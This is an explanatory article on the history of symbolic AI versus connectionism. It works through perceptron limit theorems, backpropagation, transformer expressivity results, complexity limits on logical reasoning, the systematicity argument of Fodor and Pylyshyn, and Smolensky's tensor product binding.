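# Symbolic AI and connectionism: the dispute, the predictions and how they turned out

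## What the two sides claimed

Artificial intelligence (AI) research tries to build machines able to do things that take intelligence in people, such as proving a theorem or following a conversation. Two programmes have competed in the field since the 1950s. Symbolic AI tries to build intelligence from explicit representations, such as sentences in logic, which a machine handles by stated rules and search. Connectionism tries to build or explain intelligence with networks of simple units whose connection strengths are learned from examples. Psychologists, linguists and philosophers joined the argument early because each programme implied a view of the human mind. Statistical learning, which fits probability models to data, and behaviour-based robotics, which ties a robot's sensors closely to its movements, belonged to neither camp.

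### A relation written as a rule

Take a family of twelve people. Christopher and Penelope have a daughter, Victoria. Andrew and Christine have a son, James. Victoria and James have two children, Colin and Charlotte, and four aunts and uncles complete the family. A symbolic program stores these facts as expressions, such as parent(Christopher, Victoria) and parent(Victoria, Colin). A programmer then adds one rule:

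if parent(x, y) and parent(y, z), then grandparent(x, z)

Any name can replace x, y or z, as long as the same name goes in both places where y occurs. With Christopher for x, Victoria for y and Colin for z, both conditions hold, so the program derives grandparent(Christopher, Colin), a fact that nobody typed in.

Newell and Simon gave the standard definition of this kind of machinery in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*. A symbol is a physical pattern that can be part of a larger structure called an expression. For example, "Colin" is a symbol and parent(Victoria, Colin) is an expression. An expression designates an object if the system, given the expression, can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. Some expressions, such as the grandparent rule, designate processes, and the system interprets these expressions by carrying out the processes. A physical symbol system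 is a machine that holds a changing collection of expressions and has processes that create, modify, copy and destroy them.

Finding Colin's grandparents is a search problem. In Newell and Simon's account, stating a problem means supplying a test for solutions and a generator of candidates. Here the rule's two conditions are the test. A crude generator tries each of the twelve people as x with each of the twelve as y, which makes 144 pairs, of which four pass. A better one looks up Colin's two parents and then their parents, reaching the same four grandparents in a few steps. Newell and Simon held that a machine with limited time shows intelligence by reducing search in this way, trying the likelier candidates early. They knew of no generator for chess that produced only winning moves, so a chess program had to try alternatives and judge them by rough measures.

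### The same relation learned from examples

A connectionist would use a network instead of writing a rule. A network consists of units, each with an activity between 0 and 1. Units affect one another through connections, and each connection has a weight, a number that multiplies the activity passed along it. A unit adds up its weighted inputs, x = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + …, and turns the total into its own activity by a formula such as y = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The units are arranged in layers, with input units at the bottom, output units at the top and "hidden" units in between.

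In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) gave such a network the family above and an Italian family of the same shape. Its input layer had one unit for each of the 24 people and one for each of twelve relations, such as father, wife and aunt. Hinton turned on the units for one person and one relation, such as Colin and aunt. The correct response was for the output units of Colin's two aunts to come on and the other 22 to stay off. Grandparent was not among the twelve relations, but adding it would take only one more input unit and some examples. The output units for Christopher, Penelope, Andrew and Christine should then come on when the input units for Colin and grandparent are on.

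Learning consists of changing the weights, which start out random. For each example, the training program measures the error, E = ½ Σ (y − d)², where y is an output unit's activity and d is the activity it should have. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) set out backpropagation, which computes how much each weight contributed to the error. Suppose the output unit for Christopher has an activity of 0.3 when it should have 1. For a weight on a connection from a fully active unit below, the result is (0.3 − 1) × 0.3 × (1 − 0.3) = −0.147. The minus sign means that a larger weight would reduce the error, so the program raises the weight by a small fraction of 0.147. Hidden units have no specified correct activity, so the program works out their share of the error from the units they feed, multiplying each of those units' shares by the weight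 of the connection, and moves back layer by layer.

There were 104 facts about Hinton's two families. He trained the network on 100 of them, going through the set 1,500 times, and tested it on the remaining four. He did this twice from different random weights, and the network got all four right in one run and three in the other. This was a small test, and the hidden units are more informative. Six of them had to encode the identity of all 24 people for the rest of the network. During training, one came to represent whether a person was English or Italian, another the person's generation, and a third their branch of the family, though none of these categories appeared in the input.

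Hinton's six units hold a distributed representation, in which each item is a pattern over many units and each unit takes part in many items. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) defines a local representation as one in which every item has its own unit. A distributed representation lets similar items share weights. Colin and Charlotte have the same parents, aunts and uncles, so training tends to give them similar patterns, and what the network learns about Colin's grandparents tends to carry over to Charlotte's. Distributed storage also helps a network recover from damage. The same chapter, part of Rumelhart and McClelland's *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986), describes a network that had learned to go from the spelling of words to their meaning. Random noise in its weights cut its accuracy from 99.3% to 64.3%. Retraining it on most of the words then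 also improved its answers on the few left out, because every weight helps to store every word.

Suppose Colin has a daughter, Zoe. Given one new expression, parent(Colin, Zoe), the symbolic program can derive that Victoria and James are her grandparents. The network has no input unit for Zoe, so someone must add one and train its weights. But the symbolic program needs a person who knows the rule and can state it, and nobody could write down the rules people use to recognise a face. Much of the later dispute is about how far each limit extends.

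### The hypothesis of 1976 and the opposing view

Newell and Simon presented their general claim, the physical symbol system hypothesis, in their 1975 Turing Award lecture and published it the next year. According to the hypothesis, physical symbol systems have "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Necessary" meant that anything with general intelligence will turn out, when someone analyses it, to be a physical symbol system. "Sufficient" meant that people could organise any large enough system of this kind so that it shows general intelligence. By "general intelligent action" they meant behaviour of the same scope as human intelligence, which suits the system's ends and adapts to its surroundings in any real situation, within some limits of speed and complexity.

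They presented this as a claim about nature that could turn out to be false, and compared it to the germ theory of disease, which doctors use to decide what kind of cause to look for. As evidence for sufficiency they cited working programs, such as those for chess, which had gone from merely legal play to competing with serious amateurs in ten or fifteen years. As evidence for necessity they cited psychology, where researchers recorded people thinking aloud as they solved a problem and then wrote symbolic programs that reproduced the steps. Neither behaviourism nor Gestalt psychology had shown that its mechanisms could produce intelligent behaviour in complex tasks. They therefore also counted the absence of any specific rival as evidence, though this argument would hold only until someone supplied one.

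Newell and Simon described their hypothesis as a claim about the architecture of intelligent systems, and they used "symbol" strictly, to mean a pattern that designates something. They held that symbols in this sense entered computing only with list processing in 1956, well after the first digital computers. The strict definition matters because researchers usually run neural networks on ordinary computers, which are symbol systems. If any string of digits counted as a symbol, no network run on a computer could count against the hypothesis. Under the strict definition, the question is whether the patterns that carry a network's knowledge behave like "Colin" and "parent", and researchers have to look inside the network to find out.

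The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had already taken the opposite view. His perceptron was an early learning network in which points on an artificial retina connect at random to "association" units, and the units that take part in a response gain strength. In his laboratory's magazine, Rosenblatt (1958) promised a machine that would perceive and identify its surroundings "without any human training or control". He assumed that organisms learn even the most basic similarities, so that to an untrained eye two squares would look no more alike than a square and a circle. He calculated that a modest perceptron, after training on 100 squares and 100 circles, would respond correctly to one of those figures with probability 0.92 and to a random new one with probability 0.85. He admitted in the same article that the perceptron he had developed so far drifted towards giving one answer to everything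 unless an experimenter imposed the right responses.

By 1986 the rival to the symbolic account was much more specific. Rumelhart and McClelland started from the notion that "intelligence emerges from the interactions of large numbers of simple processing units". They pointed to tasks that require combining many weak clues. Listeners take the speaker to be flying in "I saw the Grand Canyon flying to New York", but take the sheep to be grazing in "I saw the sheep grazing in the field". Grammar allows either reading of both sentences, so listeners must use what they know about sheep and canyons. Rumelhart and McClelland argued that a machine that works step by step slows down with every extra clue, whereas people speed up, and that because nerve cells are slow, the brain must weigh the clues in parallel.

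Rumelhart and McClelland argued that much apparently rule-governed behaviour arises without anything applying rules, just as a planet moves in a regular orbit without applying one. They regarded symbolic accounts as approximate descriptions of what the network does, sometimes accurate enough to be useful. They accepted that thinking over seconds and minutes runs in sequence, and that they had yet to give a full account of how people understand clauses nested inside other clauses, which symbolic programs handle with rules that can apply to their own results.

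### Three claims under one name

Much of the dispute comes from people conflating three claims. The engineering claim is about which method builds capable machines, the psychological claim is about what human minds use, and the explanatory claim, the easiest to overlook, is about which theory explains why minds have the abilities they have. For example, anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, a link that philosophers call systematicity. Even if an engineer trained a network to handle both sentences, and even if the human brain were such a network, the question of why the two abilities always come together would remain open.

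A side can be right on one of these and wrong on another. A pocket calculator adds by exact rules and outperforms any child, but that is no evidence that children add the same way. Similarly, backpropagation could outperform every other engineering method without describing how people learn. Rumelhart and colleagues wrote that backpropagation in its current form was not a plausible model of learning in brains. Hinton's reason was that it sends signals backwards through the connections, which researchers did not know to happen in the brain.

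The founders gave different weight to engineering and psychology. Newell and Simon made claims about both in one sentence, in which "sufficient" covered machines and "necessary" covered human beings and everything else intelligent. Rosenblatt's laboratory magazine had advertised a machine, but Rosenblatt (1962) insisted that a perceptron was "first and foremost a brain model, not an invention for pattern recognition". Rumelhart and McClelland were cognitive psychologists who hoped above all to reach other cognitive psychologists. Guest and Martin (2025) argue in *A Metatheory of Classical and Modern Connectionism* that before about 2010 connectionists built models to work out what their theories of the mind implied, and that since then the goal has become accurate prediction. This division is rough, but if they are right, the success of today's networks does not by itself show that connectionists'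 claims in 1986 were right.

Even the engineering claim is hard to judge. In *Looking back, looking ahead* (2021), Goel argued that the names mislead, because the symbolic side is really committed to using knowledge and the connectionist side to learning from data with little prior knowledge. So the two sides can disagree about what the same image-recognition network demonstrates. Connectionists see a system that started with no knowledge, while their opponents see knowledge in its design, such as an architecture that recognises an object wherever it appears in the picture. A contest between two programs therefore seldom tests either idea on its own.

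### From 1943 to 2026

In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described nerve cells as logical switches, an idea both programmes later drew on. By 1956 Newell, Simon and their colleague Cliff Shaw had a program that proved theorems in logic, and Rosenblatt's perceptron followed in 1958. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published theorems on the limits of perceptrons with one layer of adjustable weights, and symbolic work led the field through the 1970s. The early 1980s brought a commercial boom in expert systems, programs that reason with rules engineers write from interviews with specialists. Neural networks returned to prominence in 1986, the expert-systems market shrank at the end of the decade, and statistical methods became prominent in the 1990s. In 2012 a deep network, one with many layers, won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. In 2016 AlphaGo, which combined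 networks with tree search, beat one of the world's best Go players. Large language models, neural networks trained first to predict text and then to carry out tasks, became central to the field after 2020. They remain so in late 2026, often inside hybrid (neuro-symbolic) systems, which join a learned network to explicit rules, search, programs or a proof checker.

### What would count as a failed prediction

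Some predictions are easy to judge. A prediction that a program will do something by a certain year fails if the year passes and no program has done it. One counterexample refutes a prediction that no network of a certain kind will ever do something, but the counterexample must be a network of that kind. The success of networks with many layers of adjustable weights doesn't refute a claimed limit on networks with one. A hybrid system's success doesn't refute a claim about pure networks unless there is also an ablation, a test that removes one part of a system to see how much that part contributed.

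The founding claims are harder to refute. Newell and Simon held only that a large enough symbol system *can* be organised to show general intelligence, so no run of failed attempts could strictly refute them, although a long one would make the claim less believable. Their claim that general intelligence requires a symbol system is easier to refute, because a single generally intelligent system whose inner workings contained nothing that designates, in their sense, would be enough. Rumelhart and McClelland asked to be judged by results ("The real proof is in the pudding"), but a framework that promises useful insights can disappoint without being plainly false. Their specific undertakings, such as explaining nested clauses without recursive rules, are better tests.

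A result also has to bear on a claim that someone actually made. A language model that converses fluently after training on far more text than any child hears refutes the prediction that no network would ever converse, but not the prediction that no network could learn to converse from what a child hears.

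## Theorems about what networks and logical systems can do

A theorem can settle whether a machine of a given design could ever do a task, which no number of failed experiments can do. But researchers in both programmes have sometimes drawn conclusions from theorems that the theorems don't prove.

### The perceptron convergence theorem

The early theorems concern a single unit with adjustable weights, which fires if the weighted sum of its inputs, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, exceeds a threshold θ. If the unit fails to fire on an example when it should, the training procedure adds the example's inputs to the weights, and if it fires when it shouldn't, the procedure subtracts them. The weights don't change after a correct answer. The threshold counts as one more weight, on an input that is always on.

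Rosenblatt proved in 1962 that if some set of weights produces the right response to every example, the perceptron learning procedure will reach such a set after finitely many presentations of the examples. This is the form of the theorem given in Berkeley's *A Revisionist History of Connectionism* (1997).

Albert Novikoff's version of the proof, also from 1962, sets an upper limit on the number of corrections. It reverses the signs of the examples on which the unit should stay silent, so that correct weights give a positive total on every example. It assumes that some weight vector w* of length 1 gives a total of at least γ > 0 on each example, and that no example is longer than R. The weights w start at zero. Each correction raises the product w·w* by at least γ. It raises the squared length of w by at most R², because corrections happen only when the current total is zero or negative.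 So after k corrections kγ ≤ w·w* ≤ |w| ≤ R√k, and k can be no more than (R/γ)².

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT accepted the theorem but thought enthusiasts made too much of it. In *Perceptrons* (1969), they called it "vacuous" to cite the theorem as an assurance that learning will succeed, because a real machine has a finite number of settings and trying them all would also succeed eventually. They wanted to know how long learning takes, since γ can be tiny, and for which tasks a correct setting exists.

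### Exclusive-or

No correct setting exists for exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs, x and y, is on. A unit that computed it would have to satisfy four inequalities:

- both inputs off, unit silent: 0 ≤ θ
- only x on, unit fires: w₁ > θ
- only y on, unit fires: w₂ > θ
- both inputs on, unit silent: w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ

Adding the second and third inequalities gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ, which contradicts the fourth. Minsky and Papert (1967), in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, gave the same argument for the opposite function, which is true when the two inputs agree.

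Adding two hidden units lets the network compute XOR. Hidden unit h₁ fires if x + y exceeds 0.5, h₂ fires if x + y exceeds 1.5, and the output unit fires if h₁ − h₂ exceeds 0.5.

| x | y | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ − h₂ | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Network researchers knew of such solutions well before 1969, as Olazaran (1991) shows in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*. But they had no rule for training the first layer.

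### Parity and connectedness

The perceptron in Minsky and Papert's book is more capable than a single unit. It has a grid of points, called the "retina", and a set of fixed detectors, each of which can compute any yes-or-no function of the points it is connected to. One output unit compares a weighted sum of the detectors' outputs with a threshold. A single detector connected to both inputs can compute exclusive-or, so Minsky and Papert asked how many points each detector must be connected to as the retina grows. They wanted to know which global properties of a picture a machine can compute by adding up local evidence.

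Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron can compute parity, which is whether the number of black points is odd, only if at least one detector looks at every point. Parity depends only on how many points are black, so averaging the weights over all rearrangements of the retina's points leaves every answer unchanged. The weighted vote then becomes a polynomial in the number of black points, and its degree is at most the number of points that the largest detector looks at. As the count rises from 0 to n, the vote has to switch between "even" and "odd" n times, which requires a polynomial of degree at least n. The weights also become very large: with detectors that test whether every point in some group is black, the average weight for groups of 20 points must exceed a million.

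A figure is connected if it is all in one piece. Suppose a figure has three long parallel lines, with a short bar at each end that links the middle line to either the top line or the bottom one. The figure is connected if one bar goes to the top and the other to the bottom, but if both link to the same line, the third line is left loose. Now suppose no detector is wide enough to cover both ends. Let s be the vote minus the threshold when both bars are at the top. Moving the left bar down changes the vote by a and moving the right bar down changes it by b, so moving both changes it by a + b. To fire only for connected figures, the perceptron needs s ≤ 0, s + a > 0, s + b > 0 and s + a + b ≤ 0. With −s in place of θ, these are the four inequalities of exclusive-or, and no values satisfy them.

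A longer proof covers detectors whose points may lie anywhere on the retina. The number of points they must take as input grows without limit as the retina gets larger, and reaches many hundreds on a 100 by 100 grid.

Minsky and Papert pointed out that an ordinary serial program can easily compute both parity and connectedness, the latter with very little memory. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied in 1970 that people can't see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or even number of dots, so a model of human perception should fail at this too. Block's reply defends the perceptron as a model of human perception but not as an engineering tool, since a machine that checks whether a circuit board is in one piece has to give the right answer.

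### The "sterile" judgement

These results all concerned networks with one layer of adjustable weights. Minsky and Papert briefly discussed networks with more layers near the end of the book (pp. 231–232). They saw no reason to suppose that the perceptron's virtues would carry over, but they presented this as a forecast. They listed confirming or rejecting "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" as a research problem, and allowed that someone might discover a powerful convergence theorem for networks with many layers.

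Seventeen years later, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams quoted the passage in full in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* and said they had answered it. They had trained networks on exclusive-or hundreds of times with backpropagation, and training got stuck at a wrong solution only twice. They had also trained networks on parity with two to eight inputs. With four inputs, one network needed 2,825 presentations of each of the sixteen patterns. They conceded that they could not guarantee success on every solvable problem.

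So the forecast was wrong in practice, but nobody proved the convergence theorem that Minsky and Papert had asked for. A general one is unlikely. In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that even for a network of three threshold units, deciding whether any weights fit a given set of examples is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

Backpropagation did not refute the parity theorem either. Minsky and Papert had proved that computing parity requires at least one detector that receives every input, and in the solution that Rumelhart and colleagues describe, every hidden unit does. The first hidden unit comes on if at least one input is on, the second if at least two are, and so on, and the output adds these units with alternating signs.

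### Representing a function and learning it

Minsky and Papert themselves had noted that a network with a large enough hidden layer can compute any mapping from on-off inputs to outputs. In 1989 George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik with two colleagues, proved the corresponding result for continuous functions, known as the universal approximation theorem. A network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired if it has enough hidden units.

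The reason is easy to see with one input. Subtracting a hidden unit that switches on sharply at 0.4 from one that switches on sharply at 0.3 gives a bump between 0.3 and 0.4, and the output weights set its height. Enough narrow bumps side by side can approximate any continuous curve, as the bars of a histogram do. The theorem does not establish how many units a task needs or whether training will find the weights.

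For parity, these questions have very different answers. With 30 inputs, a network with one hidden unit for each odd pattern would need 2²⁹ units, over 500 million, while the counting network needs 30, so a compact solution exists. In a variant of the problem, 15 of the 30 inputs are chosen in secret, and each pattern is labelled by whether an odd number of the chosen inputs are on. A learner that has identified 14 of the 15 is still wrong whenever the last one is on, which is half the time, so it does no better than chance. Backpropagation follows small reductions in error, and here there are almost none until the learner has identified all 15. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Ohad Shamir and Shaked Shammah proved in 2017 that in such problems the error gradient carries almost no information about which inputs matter, and their networks made no progress at around 30 inputs.

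An explicit algorithm avoids this difficulty by treating each example as a linear equation in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. About 40 examples are normally enough to solve for all 30 unknowns by Gaussian elimination, but a few wrong labels make the method fail.

### What a transformer computes in one pass

Theorists have asked the same questions about the transformer, the network design used in essentially all large language models. A transformer reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and in each layer a mechanism called attention lets every position draw on information from others. One pass through the layers produces one new token. Because the number of layers does not grow with the input, they compare a single pass to a logic circuit of fixed depth.

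*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) collects the results for transformers. If the numbers inside the network have a fixed number of digits, one pass can solve only problems in AC⁰, the class that fixed-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve without becoming unmanageably large. Parity is not in that class. If the precision grows slowly with the length of the input, the limit rises to TC⁰, which also allows gates that turn on when most of their inputs are on. These gates can be used to count, so TC⁰ includes parity.

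*Let Me Think!* (2025) points out that a transformer probably cannot determine in one pass whether two points in an arbitrary network of links are connected. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no fixed number of layers is enough for inputs of every length.

Writing out intermediate steps, known as chain of thought, lets a transformer solve problems that it probably could not solve otherwise. One such problem is to decide, from a list of n shuffles of five cups in a row, whether the cups end in their original order. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a transformer of fixed depth can solve this problem only with written steps, unless a widely believed conjecture is false. With written steps the task is easy, because the model can write down the order after each shuffle and then needs only that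 order and the next shuffle to continue.

What a transformer can compute depends on how many steps it writes out. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that about log n steps add nothing beyond TC⁰. For example, with two possible tokens and ten steps there are only 1,024 chains, and a shallow circuit can check them all in parallel. If the number of steps may grow as a fixed power of n, transformers of one standard type solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time. With no limit on steps, they can imitate any computer program. The model writes out each move of the imitated machine. To find what is in the memory cell the machine is now reading, the model adds up the past moves, looks for the machine's last visit to that cell and copies what the machine wrote there.

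A network that gains its power by writing discrete marks in sequence and rereading them is quite different from the connectionist networks of 1986, which weighed many weak clues in parallel. It has part of what Newell and Simon thought essential to intelligence, though the theorems do not show whether the marks designate anything in their sense.

These theorems are again about representation. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) warned in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that their results do not imply that a transformer can learn to use the steps well. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) has since proved learning results for some tasks.

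### Limits on logic and search

Symbolic AI also began with an encouraging theorem, about first-order logic, the language of names, relations, "for every" and "there is" in which the grandparent rule is written. Kurt Gödel proved in about 1930 that whatever follows from a set of axioms in this language has a formal proof, so a machine that lists all possible proofs will eventually reach it. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that no procedure can correctly report, for every set of axioms and every sentence, when the sentence does not follow. One can write the workings of a program as axioms and "it stops" as a sentence, so a complete test for logic would also determine whether any given program ever stops, and Turing had shown that no program can do that.

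Suppose the family program gains a rule that every person has a mother, who is also a person. A simple prover asked whether Colin is his own ancestor derives Colin's mother, then her mother, and so on for ever, without reaching an answer. A programmer can add a check for this pattern, but Church and Turing's result means that no collection of checks covers every case. The original program avoids this problem only because it has a fixed list of people and no way to introduce new ones.

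Every question in a logic without "for every" and "there is" can be answered, but finding the answer can take too long. One such question is whether n statements, each true or false, can satisfy a given set of conditions all at once. Trying every combination means checking 2ⁿ cases. At a billion cases a second, a machine would need 13 days for 50 statements and 38 million years for 80. This growth is called the combinatorial explosion. Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that the problem is NP-complete, and few computer scientists believe that any method can avoid explosive growth on its worst cases.

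Planning is harder still. Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that for the standard representation, in which actions have preconditions and effects, deciding whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete, which most researchers believe is harder than NP-complete. This is partly because plans can be very long. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle popular with early AI researchers, moving 20 discs from one peg to another takes at least 1,048,575 moves.

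Hector Levesque and Ronald Brachman showed in the mid-1980s that a small addition to a language can make reasoning in it much harder. They studied small languages for describing classes of things, and how hard it is to determine whether one description falls under another. The first language can express "a person all of whose children are doctors" and "a person with at least one child", and a program can compare two such descriptions in time proportional to the square of their length. The second language adds a way to restrict a relation, as in "all of whose *male* children are doctors", which makes the comparison as hard as the worst problems in propositional logic.

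The new device forces the program to reason by cases. Suppose all of Ann's children who have a pet are happy, and all of her children whose pets are all dogs are happy. Then all her children are happy, because a child with no pets counts as having only dogs. To reach this conclusion, the program must consider children with and without pets separately, and each further pair of conditions can double the number of cases.

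Levesque and Brachman concluded that a designer must trade what a language can express against how fast a program can reliably reason in it. Jon Doyle and Ramesh Patil objected in 1991 that the restricted languages were too weak for real applications, and that worst-case speed is the wrong measure of usefulness. Experience has supported much of this objection. Programs for Cook's problem now routinely handle industrial cases with hundreds of thousands of statements, because those cases have structure that the programs exploit. This fits Newell and Simon's definition of intelligence by its ability to cut down search. The theorems did the most damage to the hope for one general reasoner that would be complete, expressive and fast on any problem.

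### What people read into the theorems

Many readers took *Perceptrons* (1969) as proof that neural networks were finished, though whether it did finish them for a time is a historical question. Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, retold the story as Snow White, with himself and Minsky as the huntsman sent to kill one of two sister sciences, and argued that the book had shown much less than its readers supposed. Liu (2023), in *Reading Perceptrons*, counts only two chapters on learning, while the chapters up to the tenth concern what perceptrons can represent.

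Connectionists also misread *Perceptrons*. As Berkeley notes, several remarks about the book in the 1986 *Parallel Distributed Processing* volumes are inaccurate, and the idea spread that backpropagation had refuted it. In a comment that appeared online under his name, Minsky objected that none of the theorems had changed. He also claimed that even a many-layered network could not recognise connectedness unless it had about as many layers as the retina has points. He admitted that he had no decent proof, and the claim is false. The first few layers can find which pairs of points are linked by a path of up to two steps, the next few can do the same for four steps, then eight, and so on. For 10,000 points, 14 of these rounds are enough, and the number of units grows as a fixed power of the number of points, not exponentially.

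The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961, from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, that no machine could match a human mind, because people can see the truth of a sentence that the machine cannot prove. But they can see this only if they know the machine's axioms are consistent, and for complicated axioms they generally do not know that. The argument would count equally against a neural network running on a computer. James Lighthill's 1973 report on AI for Britain's science funders blamed the combinatorial explosion for many of the field's disappointments. This criticism was fair for programs that searched blindly, but a worst-case limit does not rule out practical success. Blum and Rivest's theorem puts the same kind of limit on training neural networks, which engineers do every day.

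People now make both errors about transformers. The TC⁰ bound applies to a single pass and to inputs of unlimited length, whereas a model in use can write thousands of steps and has a maximum input, 256,000 tokens in Kolaitis and Sengupta's example. So although TC⁰ is a small class, the bound does not show that language models cannot reason. In the proofs that transformers can imitate arbitrary programs, a mathematician chooses the weights. Training may never find those weights, so the proofs do not show that a trained transformer can do whatever a program can.

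## The argument that thought needs structured symbols

Even if a large enough network can compute whatever a symbolic program can, it may still be the wrong account of how people think. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn made this objection in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), and both sides have argued over their version of it ever since. They accepted that an engineer could build any computer out of network units. Their argument is about why minds have the abilities they have, so theorems about what networks can represent don't bear on it.

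Fodor and Pylyshyn also accepted that connectionists believe in mental representations. A connectionist who labels a unit "John" is saying that its activity stands for John. They disagreed with connectionists over whether the representation of a complex thought has parts, as a sentence has words.

### Abilities that come in families

Native speakers who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. A traveller relying on a phrase book might learn to say "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" but not "Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat". Words can be learned separately, as a person can know "cat" and not "deciduous conifer". The link between a native speaker's ability to say one sentence and the other must therefore come from the way words combine. Fodor and Pylyshyn held that thought is systematic in the same way, because understanding a sentence involves thinking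 the thought it expresses.

An older argument for structured thought started from productivity, the ability to understand endlessly many sentences. Connectionists could deny that people have this ability, since nobody follows a sentence of a thousand clauses. Systematicity requires only short, everyday sentences. The argument runs as follows:

1. Abilities to think come in linked families. Nobody can think that John loves Mary without being able to think that Mary loves John.
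2. A classical architecture, meaning a mind organised as symbolic AI supposes, provides this link by default. Its representation of "John loves Mary" contains symbols for John, loving and Mary, joined by a rule that applies to any names. A mind with these parts and this rule can also build "Mary loves John".
3. A network can have the link or lack it. Nothing in the definition of a network requires one that can represent "John loves Mary" to be able to represent "Mary loves John".
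4. So connectionists face a dilemma. If their networks have no structured representations, they leave the link unexplained. If their networks do have them, and process them according to their structure, then the networks merely implement a symbol system, and the symbols do the explaining.

Fodor and Pylyshyn expected abilities to come in linked families well beyond language. An animal without systematic thought might be able to learn to choose a picture of a square larger than a triangle, but not one of a triangle larger than a square. They conceded that this was an empirical question and were "prepared to bet" that such animals are rare. Inferences seem to be linked too. People who conclude that John went to the store from "John and Mary went to the store" also conclude it from "John, Mary and Susan went to the store." A network could be wired to draw the conclusion from lists of three or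 five people but not four, or only from sentences it had learned on a certain day.

Distributed representation does not automatically solve the problem. Hinton had suggested units that stand for a person in a particular role, such as John-as-lover. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that John-as-lover and John-as-beloved are then separate items with no more in common than any other two, so a mind could have either without the other. A connectionist could choose to build only networks that have both, but they argued that the connectionist would then have to explain why nature builds only such networks, and that the only known mechanism was a classical architecture.

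To explain implementation, they pointed out that an ordinary computer is also a network of switches through which excitation spreads. Nobody would describe how it processes a payroll that way, because the program and its data explain the result. They did not object to networks as an account of how the brain carries out symbol processing, but thought psychologists might then learn no more from networks than from biochemistry.

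A classical machine must represent its data explicitly, such as the structure of the sentence it is working on, but all its rules can be wired in. Rumelhart and McClelland's point that behaviour can be regular without anything applying rules therefore doesn't affect Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument.

The weakest step is the claim about networks, because it describes them before any training. A child or a language model learns from examples, and learning might be the missing mechanism. Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* that Fodor and Pylyshyn never denied that a network could have compositional abilities, so a single example would not contradict them. A training method that reliably produced such networks would contradict their main criticism, but Woydt and colleagues think that no method has yet done so.

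### Smolensky's reply

Fodor and Pylyshyn wrote that there were "no serious proposals" for building structured representations into networks. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky soon proposed one, and he explains in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990) that the work began as a response to their attack. He wanted to do more than implement symbolic programs in a network, because he expected such an implementation to be faster and to survive hardware faults but to be "just as brittle" as the original programs.

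The difficulty shows up with two people and two roles. Let each be a pattern over two units:

- John = (1, 0) and Mary = (0, 1)
- lover = (1, 0) and beloved = (0, 1)

Adding patterns is the simplest way to represent several things at once, but the sum doesn't show who loves whom. John plus Mary is (1, 1) for both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John". Smolensky solved this by binding each person, the "filler", to a role before adding. Binding uses the outer product, which multiplies every number in the filler's pattern by every number in the role's pattern and arranges the results in a grid.

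For "John loves Mary", binding John to the lover role gives a grid with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), and binding Mary to the beloved role gives a grid with rows (0, 0) and (0, 1). Adding the two gives the first grid below. The same procedure for "Mary loves John" gives the second.

| | "John loves Mary" | "Mary loves John" |
|---|---|---|
| first row | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| second row | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |

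To find the lover, the network multiplies the grid by the lover pattern, (1, 0). For the first sentence, the top row gives 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1 and the bottom row gives 0 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 0, so the answer is (1, 0), the pattern for John. For the second sentence, the same multiplication gives (0, 1), the pattern for Mary. Multiplying by the beloved pattern gives the person loved.

In this example every person and every role has its own unit, but the method also works with distributed patterns. If beloved is (0.6, 0.8), which overlaps with lover, the grid for "John loves Mary" has rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying the grid by the lover pattern then gives (1, 0.6), which is John with some of Mary mixed in. Smolensky proved that a corrected pattern removes this interference completely as long as no role's pattern is a weighted sum of the others. Here the corrected pattern for lover is (1, −0.75),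 and multiplying the grid by it gives (1, 0), the pattern for John.

Hinton's family network needed an extra input unit to represent Colin's daughter Zoe. Smolensky's scheme can represent her with a new pattern, such as (0.8, 0.6), over the existing units. Binding Zoe to the lover role and Mary to the beloved role gives a matrix with rows (0.8, 0) and (0.6, 1). Multiplying this matrix by the original lover pattern, (1, 0), recovers Zoe's pattern, (0.8, 0.6).

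A fixed network can hold more roles than it has role units, but it then makes errors. If the role patterns are random, the expected interference between two of them shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of role units. With 100 units, the expected total interference becomes as strong as the correct answer at about 13 bindings. The answers get gradually worse as bindings are added, whereas a memory with 13 separate slots has no room for a fourteenth item.

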